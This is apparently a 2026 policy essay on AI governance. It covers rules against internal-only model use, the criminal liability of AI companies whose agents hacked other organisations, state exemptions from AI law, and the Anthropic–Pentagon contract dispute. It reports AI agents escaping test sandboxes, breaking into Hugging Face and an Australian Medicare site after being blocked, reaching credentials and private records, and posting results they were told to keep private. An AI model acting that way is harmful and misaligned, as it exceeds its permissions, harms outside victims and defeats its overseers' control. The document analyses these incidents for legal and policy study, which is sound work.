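Brinton proposes allowing AI companies to do internal research and development only with models they have released to the public. He thinks the current gap between internal and public models leaves people uninformed and needlessly intensifies the race between companies. He says that the rule would not slow AI enough by itself, but that it is clear, would preserve the companies' revenue, and would let the United States stay ahead of China.

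Amodei suggested a law under which a company must wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a newly trained model to help build a stronger one. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) proposes a stricter version, in which the company must have the model on public release for at least 90 days of that wait. Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to grow otherwise, because preparing a model for release distracts a company from the race to build stronger AI. It takes classifiers, legal work and training in skills that AI research does not need, such as slide design. He adds that each release may provoke voters who fear for their jobs, a risk companies avoid by keeping their research out of sight.

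Patel mainly argues that a company that does not trust a model with the public should trust it even less to build its successor. He compares this to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park, then leaving it at home with the baby. The comparison fits a model that deceives the people who monitor it, which would be dangerous anywhere and perhaps most dangerous when training another model, but not a model whose only fault is that it does whatever it is told. A few hundred known engineers might use that obedient model safely for a year, while one of a hundred million anonymous users would soon ask it for help making a weapon. Patel thinks internal research needs at least the safeguards that a public model needs, but a company has to protect a public model against strangers who try repeatedly to trick it, which its own engineers have less reason to do.

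The proposal's greatest risk is that it would speed up releases. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public for more than three months while others repaired software. Under Brinton's rule, Anthropic's researchers would have had to work without Mythos during that time, and every extra week of caution would have put them another week behind. Some companies would respond by testing less. Patel's 90-day clock makes this worse in one respect because it starts only when the model is public, so a company that releases a month late also starts its research a month late. Amodei's clock starts when training ends, so a company would have no reason to hurry the release, but it could also choose not to release the model at all without delaying its research.

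Patel tries to limit the danger by letting companies add safeguards to the public version. He would accept the release of Fable as permission to use Mythos, and he would let a public model refuse to do advanced AI research so that foreign rivals could not use it for that during the wait. These exceptions give up much of what the rule was meant to achieve, though they seem sensible. The public could see roughly how strong the model was, but the company would have a version with fewer refusals, and outsiders could not use theirs for the research that mattered most. A company might also technically release a model but charge a price nobody would pay. A workable law would have to specify how many people must be able to use the model, and someone other than the company would have to decide when it was safe enough to release.

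Somebody must also be free to test a model before its release, so the rule needs an exception for safety work. Anthropic has already adopted a waiting period with such an exception. According to Tech Trenches, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, but may use it for alignment, security and safety work. The company decides which work is which, and nobody outside can watch. Fourteen days is also much shorter than a gap of two months or more.

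How much the proposal would hurt American companies depends on how close their rivals are. At the rate of progress METR measured, Anthropic's best model gains about seven points in 90 days, so researchers under Patel's rule would work with noticeably weaker tools. Government evaluators judged one leading Chinese model to be about eight months behind the best American ones in May 2026, and another about six months behind in July. A 90-day wait would use up a good part of that lead but not all, which gives Brinton some support. However, Chinese developers were catching up, and the rule would not apply to them.

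Brinton's proposal would do most to make insiders live with what they give the public when it comes to early access and stronger models. Researchers who could work only with a released model would have a reason to care how good it was, and people outside would know roughly what the researchers had. But the rule covers only research and development. An executive could obey it and still use the helpful-only model to compile a file on a neighbour, unless the company or the law separately limited who may use that model and let someone outside her control read the records.

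## What happened when AI companies' own systems broke into other people's computers?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXSI all forbid their users to hack, and hacking is a crime in most countries. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were running themselves broke into other organisations' computers. Nobody has shown that any employee told the agents to do this. But a person who deliberately ordered the same break-ins could go to prison, so the incidents are a good test of whether the law binds those who control AI as it binds their users.

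### Hugging Face, Medicare and other targets

In July, OpenAI tested how well two of its models could hack. It removed their usual safeguards and ran them on computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. As Transformer reported, the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, including the answers to the test. About 700 agents allegedly took part over roughly two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Hugging Face confirmed that the agents had reached five customer datasets, according to *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* in the Vietnamese newspaper Sài Gòn Giải Phóng.

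OpenAI said it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July.

OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and it had made only 27 of those cases public. The count is OpenAI's own, and not all of the cases were confirmed attacks, but some were serious. Stanciuc lists RubyGems, a library of shared code, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, among the organisations affected. At some others, agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. In one case, agents gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's own passwords.

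In the Australian case, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria in June. When a statistics website run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, blocked its access to some of the data, the agent found a way in and read internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct consequences minor. Ministers said at first that the agent's visits to three other government sites looked normal. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*, OpenAI later disclosed that agents had used an exposed access key for a Victorian health system and had extracted hidden details from a fire-history database in New South Wales.

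Australia learned of OpenAI's Medicare breach nearly three months after it happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, using emails that the government released to parliament. The agent got in on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, and on 10 September it emailed the agency that runs Medicare. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*, the deputy prime minister had met Sam Altman about a week before that email, although Altman may not have known about the incident.

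OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public and described the problem as a "security vulnerability". An outside researcher would have reported a flaw in much the same way, but OpenAI's agent had already exploited this one. The government was slow too, because although staff opened the email the next day, the prime minister's office did not hear of it for nine days.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency, a Turkish news service. One of the models published harmful software that ran on 15 systems. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

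American law may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Transformer quotes Mackenzie Arnold, who works on AI law, as saying that the attack seemingly would not count as a reportable incident in California, New York or Illinois. At a hearing in October, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to notify their agents' victims, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Both said they would welcome a law requiring them to do so.

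### What the prosecution would have to prove

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Its most commonly used offence covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or beyond their authorisation, and obtains information from it. So a prosecutor has to prove both that the defendant had no permission for the access and that he meant to do it.

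A defendant can be guilty without having meant any harm. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that spread by itself across the early internet. A design mistake made it copy itself much faster than he had expected, and thousands of computers slowed down or crashed. He argued that he had not intended the damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had intended the program to enter computers he had no right to use. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of about $10,000.

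Like Morris, OpenAI released programs that did more than it wanted. But Morris wanted his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI wanted its agents to attack only the practice targets it had set up. In the Medicare case, it had not asked for any hacking.

If the executive in dispute with her neighbour tells an agent to break into his email, she is guilty of a crime, and her job is no defence. If she asks it only to summarise the planning application and, without being told to, it breaks into his email to look for useful letters, the intrusion is the same, but she did not intend it and has probably committed no crime. If she then reads the letters and tells the agent to go back for more, she does intend the second intrusion.

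Australian law leads to a similar result. Under section 478.1 of the federal Criminal Code, a person commits an offence by causing unauthorised access to restricted data, if he intends to cause the access and knows that it is unauthorised. A person causes access if his conduct substantially contributes to it. OpenAI built the agent, gave it the task and ran it without the safeguards of its public models, so it would struggle to deny that it had contributed. Prosecutors would find it much harder to prove intention and knowledge. An engineer would have had both if he had watched the website block the agent and then told the agent to get round the block.

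These offences don't cover merely careless access by anyone, so a student whose agent broke into the same website while helping with an essay would have the same defence as an AI company. Victims who sue under the American Act also have to show that the access was intentional, and Congress barred them from using the Act to sue over negligently designed software. They would have to rely on other laws, such as the law of negligence.

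### When does an accident stop being an accident?

The defence gets weaker each time the same thing happens. Under the Australian Criminal Code, a person intends a result if he means to bring it about or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Someone whose agent breaks into a website once can say it took him by surprise, but that is harder to say after 80 losses of control.

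OpenAI can reasonably answer that no engineer who started a run could have expected it to end in a break-in. According to Information Age, the review that uncovered the Medicare incident covered billions of training and evaluation runs, and eighty failures among that many make a failure in any particular run extremely unlikely. But the executives who decided to carry out billions of runs could be almost certain that some would fail, just as an airline's managers know some luggage will go missing this year without knowing whose. Courts have not settled whether to ask what OpenAI expected of one run or of the whole programme, and the answer could decide a case. OpenAI's staff could not have taken the Medicare break-in as a warning, because they had not yet found it when the Hugging Face attack happened a month later.

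Australian law also allows a court to attribute intention to a company whose culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has made what sounds like a similar allegation under different laws, calling the Hugging Face attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety. But the Australian rule normally requires a prohibited act by an employee, agent or officer of the company. In law, an *agent* is someone with authority to act for someone else, and it is doubtful that software could count as one.

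OpenAI says its agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed", while Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given where and how OpenAI chose to run the test (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). These claims could both be true, because an action can be foreseeable even if nobody directed it. In criminal law, knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk is recklessness, but recklessness about the access itself is not enough for either of these hacking offences.

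### What the companies suffered

The companies imposed the quickest penalties on themselves. OpenAI had already withdrawn one internal model after the model posted some test results online despite an instruction to keep them private. OpenAI restored staff access after improving the safeguards. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in late September the Associated Press reported a wider pause affecting its latest models. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

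If a small web-design firm rented agents from OpenAI and those agents spent two and a half days inside Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI could close the firm's account without proving that anyone at the firm had meant it to happen. The firm could appeal, but only to OpenAI. A pause in training must have cost OpenAI far more money than a closed account would cost the firm. But OpenAI chose when its own pauses began, how much they covered and what would end them, while the firm would have no such control over the closure of its account.

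Outside investigations followed. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls had violated consumer-protection law, as Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. In September, Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. Reuters reported that month that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer and competition law, was investigating several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Axios, that investigation was under way before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so it cannot have begun as a punishment for the attack.

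Private groups also sued. By the end of September, OpenAI faced a suit asking a judge to stop its agents from hacking again, on the ground that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the suit had no merit. Other nonprofit groups have sued Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI together, claiming that the companies knowingly build technology that poses catastrophic risks, according to CBS News' *Major AI developers can't control their own tech, lawsuit alleges*.

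Bonta's suit, filed on 16 November, is probably the most serious of these. He accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of misleading people about its testing, in breach of California's Unfair Competition Law. Neither claim requires him to prove that OpenAI meant its agents to break into anything, as a hacking charge would. He wants a court order making OpenAI change its practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

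The size of the fines depends on what counts as a violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe about $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If each user OpenAI misled counted as a separate violation, the total could be enormous. The order to change its practices may matter more than the fines, because OpenAI couldn't lift it at will, the way it can lift a pause.

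OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). His objection has some merit, since Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations and Bonta's suit does not name Anthropic. Rules should be enforced equally among developers, as well as between developers and users. But OpenAI has acknowledged far more incidents, and a prosecutor may begin with the largest case without favouring other developers.

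The suit names OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. It also lists 100 unnamed defendants, which lets the state add people or companies later. Unless the state adds executives, nobody who decided how to run the tests will have to pay anything personally. This matters if, as Kolodny holds, people can be inferior only to other people. An executive whose company pays the fine is in much the same position as a member of Congress whose harassment settlement once came out of a Treasury account. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, concludes that the people in charge of AI companies should be criminally liable, because the companies are too rich for fines to hurt.

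### Australia's decision

Australia came closest to openly asking whether OpenAI had committed a crime. In September, Albanese said that an inquiry would examine whether the company could be charged, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry. The government announced its response on 10 November, and the Guardian reported that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

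The government has not explained why. When a reporter asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). His government published the inquiry's 18 recommendations but not its report, apparently for national security reasons. Those reasons may justify withholding the details of how the agent got in, but not obviously the legal reasoning. Australians could learn from that reasoning whether OpenAI avoided charges because it lacked intent, because the evidence was weak, or because ministers preferred not to pursue the company.

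### Accident or special treatment?

The innocent explanation is strong. Criminal law distinguishes someone who throws a stone through a window from someone who trips and falls against it. OpenAI had no evident reason to want its agents to access a table of Australian medicine statistics, and it eventually reported what they had done. If the police would also leave a student alone in the same position, OpenAI has not received special treatment.

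People without a company behind them often go through a lot before anyone accepts that they meant no harm. In April 2018, police in Halifax, Canada, arrested a 19-year-old who had downloaded about 7,000 documents from a provincial government's freedom-of-information website. He had assumed they were all public, but around 250 contained private information. According to CBC, about 15 officers searched his family's home and took computers. The police dropped the case the next month, after concluding that he had no criminal intent.

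Something similar can happen to employees of a small firm. In 2019, sheriff's deputies in Iowa jailed two security testers overnight for entering a courthouse, although the state's court administration had hired their company, Coalfire, to try to get in. Prosecutors dropped the charges months later.

Both cases support the innocent explanation in one respect, because a lack of criminal intent eventually counted in favor of a teenager and two employees, as it may have for OpenAI. They also suggest that the inequality may lie in who investigates. In Halifax the police took the computers and worked out the young man's intentions for themselves. OpenAI searched its own records, decided what had happened and told the authorities four weeks after writing it down. Australia did start a forensic investigation, but OpenAI holds the best evidence of what its staff knew. Bonta complains that the company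 answered his subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

Two cases that made the news because they were embarrassing can't establish a pattern, and neither involved an AI agent. Better evidence would come from ordinary cases in which a hobbyist's or small firm's agent breaks into a website without being told to. OpenAI has been treated like everyone else if the police in those cases accept the owner's account and prosecutors decline to charge, but not if the police seize the owner's computers, or prosecutors charge him and leave a court to decide what he intended. Prosecutors could help by publishing their reasons when they decide not to charge a developer, as some already do after police shootings.

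The companies' internal messages would also help show whether the break-ins were accidents. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping before the Hugging Face attack, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Missing the signs would be negligence. If executives saw them and went ahead because a delay would have been expensive, it would be much too lenient to call the attack an accident.

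Officials may also be lenient for reasons unrelated to intent. The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) describes the Australian government as trying to punish AI companies for poor safety without discouraging them from investing, a concern that would not arise with a teenager in Halifax. But dependence on an industry does not always make a government lenient. California sued OpenAI despite benefiting from AI investment. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI companies attracted $366 billion in venture capital to the state in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

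### A crime of failing to prevent harm

Australia may change the law so that intent matters less. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The government has accepted a recommendation to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a model does something harmful and the company responsible for developing it "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Australia already has a similar offence for companies whose employees or other associates bribe foreign officials, with a defence for companies that had adequate procedures to stop them.

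The proposal would put a heavier duty on developers than on their users. This seems fair, because a developer can retrain a model, monitor it and cut it off from the internet, while a user mostly has to accept it as it is. It would also make prosecutors' work more manageable, because they could ask whether OpenAI's test environment was secure enough and whether anyone was watching, instead of trying to find an intention that nobody may have had. Much would depend on what counts as a reasonable step, and a small developer could be convicted for lacking precautions that only a rich one can afford.

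The government plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027, and Albanese did not directly say whether the Medicare break-in would have violated it. The recommendation concerns companies, so unless parliament adds a duty on the people who run them, an executive who approved a careless test would still face no charge, though her company might.

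## Are governments bound by the limits placed on other users of AI?

Governments write the laws on AI, and their soldiers, spies and police also use it. A private detective who used facial recognition to identify everyone at a protest march would almost certainly break EU data-protection law. The police or an intelligence service might be allowed to do the same, depending on the exemptions that governments have written for themselves and perhaps on their contract with the company that made the software.

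### State exemptions in the EU AI Act

Article 2(3) of the AI Act exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the purpose, not on who uses the system. A private contractor that uses AI to scan a march for an intelligence service is exempt, but if the service lends its system to detectives investigating burglaries, the Act covers that use.

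The EU had little choice about part of this, because its treaties leave national security to the member states. The Act's recitals also state that international law is a better framework for regulating lethal force. Still, a government that dislikes a protest march has an incentive to call it a security matter. In 2020 the EU's highest court held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security, but that case concerned orders to telecoms companies to hand over data, not a security service's use of its own equipment.

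The police have less freedom. Article 5 bans them from identifying people remotely in public places in real time, such as by matching faces on a live video feed against a database. They may do it only to look for missing people and victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find a suspect in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Their country must first pass a law allowing it, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency the police can start without approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours and delete everything if it is refused.

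None of these exceptions covers identifying people because they marched. Hungary came close to testing this in March 2025, when its parliament passed a law that let the police ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. The maximum fine was about €500, so the offence was far too minor for an exception. A government could reply that its police compare photographs after the march, which the Act regulates but does not ban. Huge crowds marched in Budapest that June, and the police later said they would not punish the marchers.

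Public bodies may also escape the fines. A company that breaks one of the Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but under Article 99(8) each member state decides to what extent its own public authorities can be fined. EU data-protection law gives states the same choice. Germany used it to exempt its authorities from fines, while Ireland capped fines at €1 million for most public bodies.

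There is a decent argument for exempting police from fines. Fining a police force moves public money from one account to another, and the officers who scanned the marchers lose nothing, just as members of Congress lost nothing when the Treasury paid their harassment settlements. An order to stop scanning and delete the results would do more for the marchers. But a state that exempts its police for this reason should have some other penalty for the officials responsible, and Article 99(8) does not require one. The Act is stricter with public bodies than with most companies in one respect. Once its rules on high-risk uses take effect, public bodies will have to assess how a high-risk system might affect people's fundamental rights before they use it.

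### Rules for American agencies

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21 on how agencies may use AI. Its strictest rules are for *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency that used AI to decide who gets disability benefits would have to test the system first, assess its effects, monitor it, train the staff who run it, and make sure a person could intervene. It would also have to seek feedback from the public and give people who lost their benefits a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply and were then supposed to stop using any high-impact system that didn't meet the rules.

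An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular system, whereas a company that uses AI to choose tenants cannot waive the law on housing discrimination. To grant a waiver, the officer must find in writing that the requirement would increase the overall risk to rights or safety, or would seriously obstruct critical work, and must report the waiver to OMB. Some waivers are sensible, such as one that keeps a wildfire warning system running in August when an assessment is late. But the officer works for the agency that wants the waiver, and someone who loses benefits generally can't sue an agency just for ignoring an OMB memorandum.

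M-25-21 does not apply to *national security systems*, which include computer systems used in intelligence, military command, and weapons. The Biden administration wrote a separate framework for these in October 2024. It banned some uses, including tracking people solely for exercising constitutional rights such as free speech, but let officials waive many of its other requirements. President Trump ordered a review of his predecessor's AI policies in January 2025. Whatever remains of the framework is presidential policy, which a president can withdraw without asking Congress.

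The Constitution, the surveillance statutes and the law of war still apply to government AI systems, but lawmakers did not write them with AI in mind. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says that no rules specifically regulate general-purpose AI in the military. Autonomous weapons are covered by Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. The directive does not ban weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Senior officials must review most such weapons before the military develops or fields them, but the deputy secretary can waive that review when the military need is urgent. The department wrote the directive and can rescind it, although Congress requires notice of any changes.

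### Anthropic's two restrictions

A developer's contract is one of the few limits on military AI that the military does not write for itself. In 2026 a dispute over two restrictions in Anthropic's contract went to court. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which relies mostly on undisputed facts.

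American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security work. The usage policy for Claude Gov already allowed things that Anthropic forbids ordinary customers to do, such as offensive hacking, but it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Only the contract imposed these two restrictions. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked the model, or alter or shut down a model it had delivered.

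In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered that every contract for AI services permit any lawful use.

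On 24 February he gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a *supply-chain risk*, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to see how he could have believed both that Claude was too dangerous to use and that the country could not do without it.

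Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products and accused it of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designations on 3 March. The next morning one of his under secretaries, who was still negotiating with Amodei, wrote of the latest draft contract that "we are very close here".

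The government's lawyers did not defend everything that Hegseth had announced. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the court that military contractors could still use Claude for other customers. They also dropped the claim that Anthropic could secretly access a model the Pentagon was already using.

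### What the courts decided

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and they reached opposite results.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it |
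| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted because of the contract dispute |
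| Did Anthropic have a right to be heard first? | Yes | No, a hearing afterwards was enough |

The Washington case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, whatever its reasons. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports, but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse a task the military needed. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive or subversive, since it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously" in the same sentence.

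Henderson's reading seems better. Every developer trains its models not to do certain things, so on the majority's reading the Pentagon could designate any of them. National Law Review points out that the ruling might even cover an ordinary software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. The government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. If every supplier breaks a rule and officials enforce it against the one they have quarrelled with, they have the kind of discretion that Hayek wanted general rules to remove.

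The majority had some evidence that refusals cause trouble. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) mentions that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This appears to be an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that Judge Lin also examined. She found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Such refusals are a reason to give vetted scientists a different version, which is roughly what Claude Gov was for the military.

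Both courts had a point about whether the government was punishing speech. The Washington judges' view is supported by the fact that Hegseth's ultimatum concerned the contract, and that Anthropic could apparently have avoided the threatened penalties by accepting his terms. But a contract dispute doesn't explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a company that made boots for the army should stop using it for its payroll. Judge Lin's explanation, that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, fits the breadth of the original orders much better.

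Neither case is over. The government's appeal against the March injunction was on hold while the Washington court decided the other case. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of that court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

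Even a complete victory in court would not make the Pentagon accept Anthropic's restrictions. Judge Lin's order leaves the Pentagon free to buy AI from anyone, so the most Anthropic can win is the right to refuse without being blacklisted.

### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement permits the model's use for all lawful purposes, but the published terms forbid using it to direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The relevant department policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen it. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against deliberately monitoring Americans, including with personal data the government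 has bought.

Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon were "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the business, and in one respect OpenAI's arrangement could bind the Pentagon more tightly than Anthropic's did. OpenAI said it would run the models on its own cloud, with its own safeguards and with security-cleared staff involved. Anthropic's contract had stricter terms, but the company had no way to check whether the Pentagon was following them. The value of OpenAI's arrangement depends on whether its staff would stop an operation that the Pentagon's lawyers had approved.

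Other companies kept less control. xAI reportedly agreed in February 2026 to allow all lawful uses of its AI on classified systems. The Information reported in April that Google had agreed to similar terms. Google's contract reportedly states that its AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful operations, and requires Google to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

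Civilian agencies may get similar terms. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, published a draft clause under which suppliers would license their AI for any lawful government purpose. Their systems could not refuse work on the basis of the supplier's discretionary policies. If a developer's public model refuses some lawful requests, changing its usage policy would not be enough, and it would have to supply agencies with a model that doesn't refuse them.

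Ordinary users have no such bargaining power. If Claude refuses to help a novelist with a scene that is legal to write, the novelist can't demand a version that allows all lawful uses.

### Should an elected government take rules from a company?

Hegseth said that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". His statement includes insults, but it also makes a serious argument. Americans vote on who commands the army, but nobody outside Anthropic has a vote on who runs the company. If Amodei can decide which lawful operations the army may carry out with its best tools, he has power over soldiers and citizens that they have no equal chance to influence. Kolodny's theory gives them a reason to object even if he uses that power wisely.

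The practical worry is that a company might interfere at the worst moment, for example by making an officer who faces incoming missiles wait for a software executive to answer the phone. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank sympathetic to Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business but should not keep control over lawful military uses of a system on which missions depend. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions.

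That is a good reason not to buy a system on such terms, but a poor reason to punish the company for offering them, particularly when Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Contractors refuse work all the time, and a printer who won't print army recruitment posters isn't controlling the army. The comparison is weaker for AI because there are thousands of printers but only a few companies that can build the most capable models. If all of them insisted on the same restriction, their executives would in effect be making military policy.

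But the democratic argument is about who writes the rules, and Congress is also an elected alternative to Anthropic. It could write both of Anthropic's restrictions into law, and they would then no longer be rules imposed by a company. It could also allow autonomous weapons under conditions that it sets and can check. Hegseth's demand would leave these choices with his own department until Congress acts.

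Companies are also unreliable protectors of the public's rights. Forethought notes that government contracts often bar the developer from keeping data, so it cannot see how officials use its model. A developer may also give way when a large contract is at stake. Anthropic refused to give way and lost the Pentagon's business, and competitors took its place almost immediately. Opponents of mass surveillance may welcome Anthropic's refusal, but they would be unwise to count on the next company to do the same.

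The opposing argument starts from the government's control over its own rules. The Pentagon wrote Directive 3000.09, and a civilian agency's own chief AI officer can waive OMB's rules. If the only outside limit is that uses must be lawful, then only the law binds the state, because rules it can waive do not bind it. The argument therefore depends on how much the law forbids and who decides what it means.

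### Does "lawful use" constrain an agency?

The phrase adds little on autonomous weapons. No American statute bans a weapon that picks its own targets. The law of war does require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm, so a commander could not lawfully use a weapon that was very bad at telling them apart. But Anthropic objected that Claude might be wrong too often, and the Pentagon's own lawyers and testers would decide what error rate was acceptable.

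The Pentagon and Anthropic seemed almost to agree on surveillance. Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman, said that the Pentagon had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance was illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, it is hard to see how Anthropic's restriction would have hindered the Pentagon. The Pentagon may have objected on principle to a company setting the limit, or the restriction may have mattered because government lawyers can define "surveillance" much more narrowly than other people do.

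In 2018 the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to get records of a person's movements from his phone company. Data brokers collect similar information from apps and sell it. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, told a senator that it did not think the Court's decision required a warrant for location data that it bought. So an agency might buy the movements of every phone at a march, use an AI model to work out who owned them, and regard all of it as lawful, without a court ever considering whether it was.

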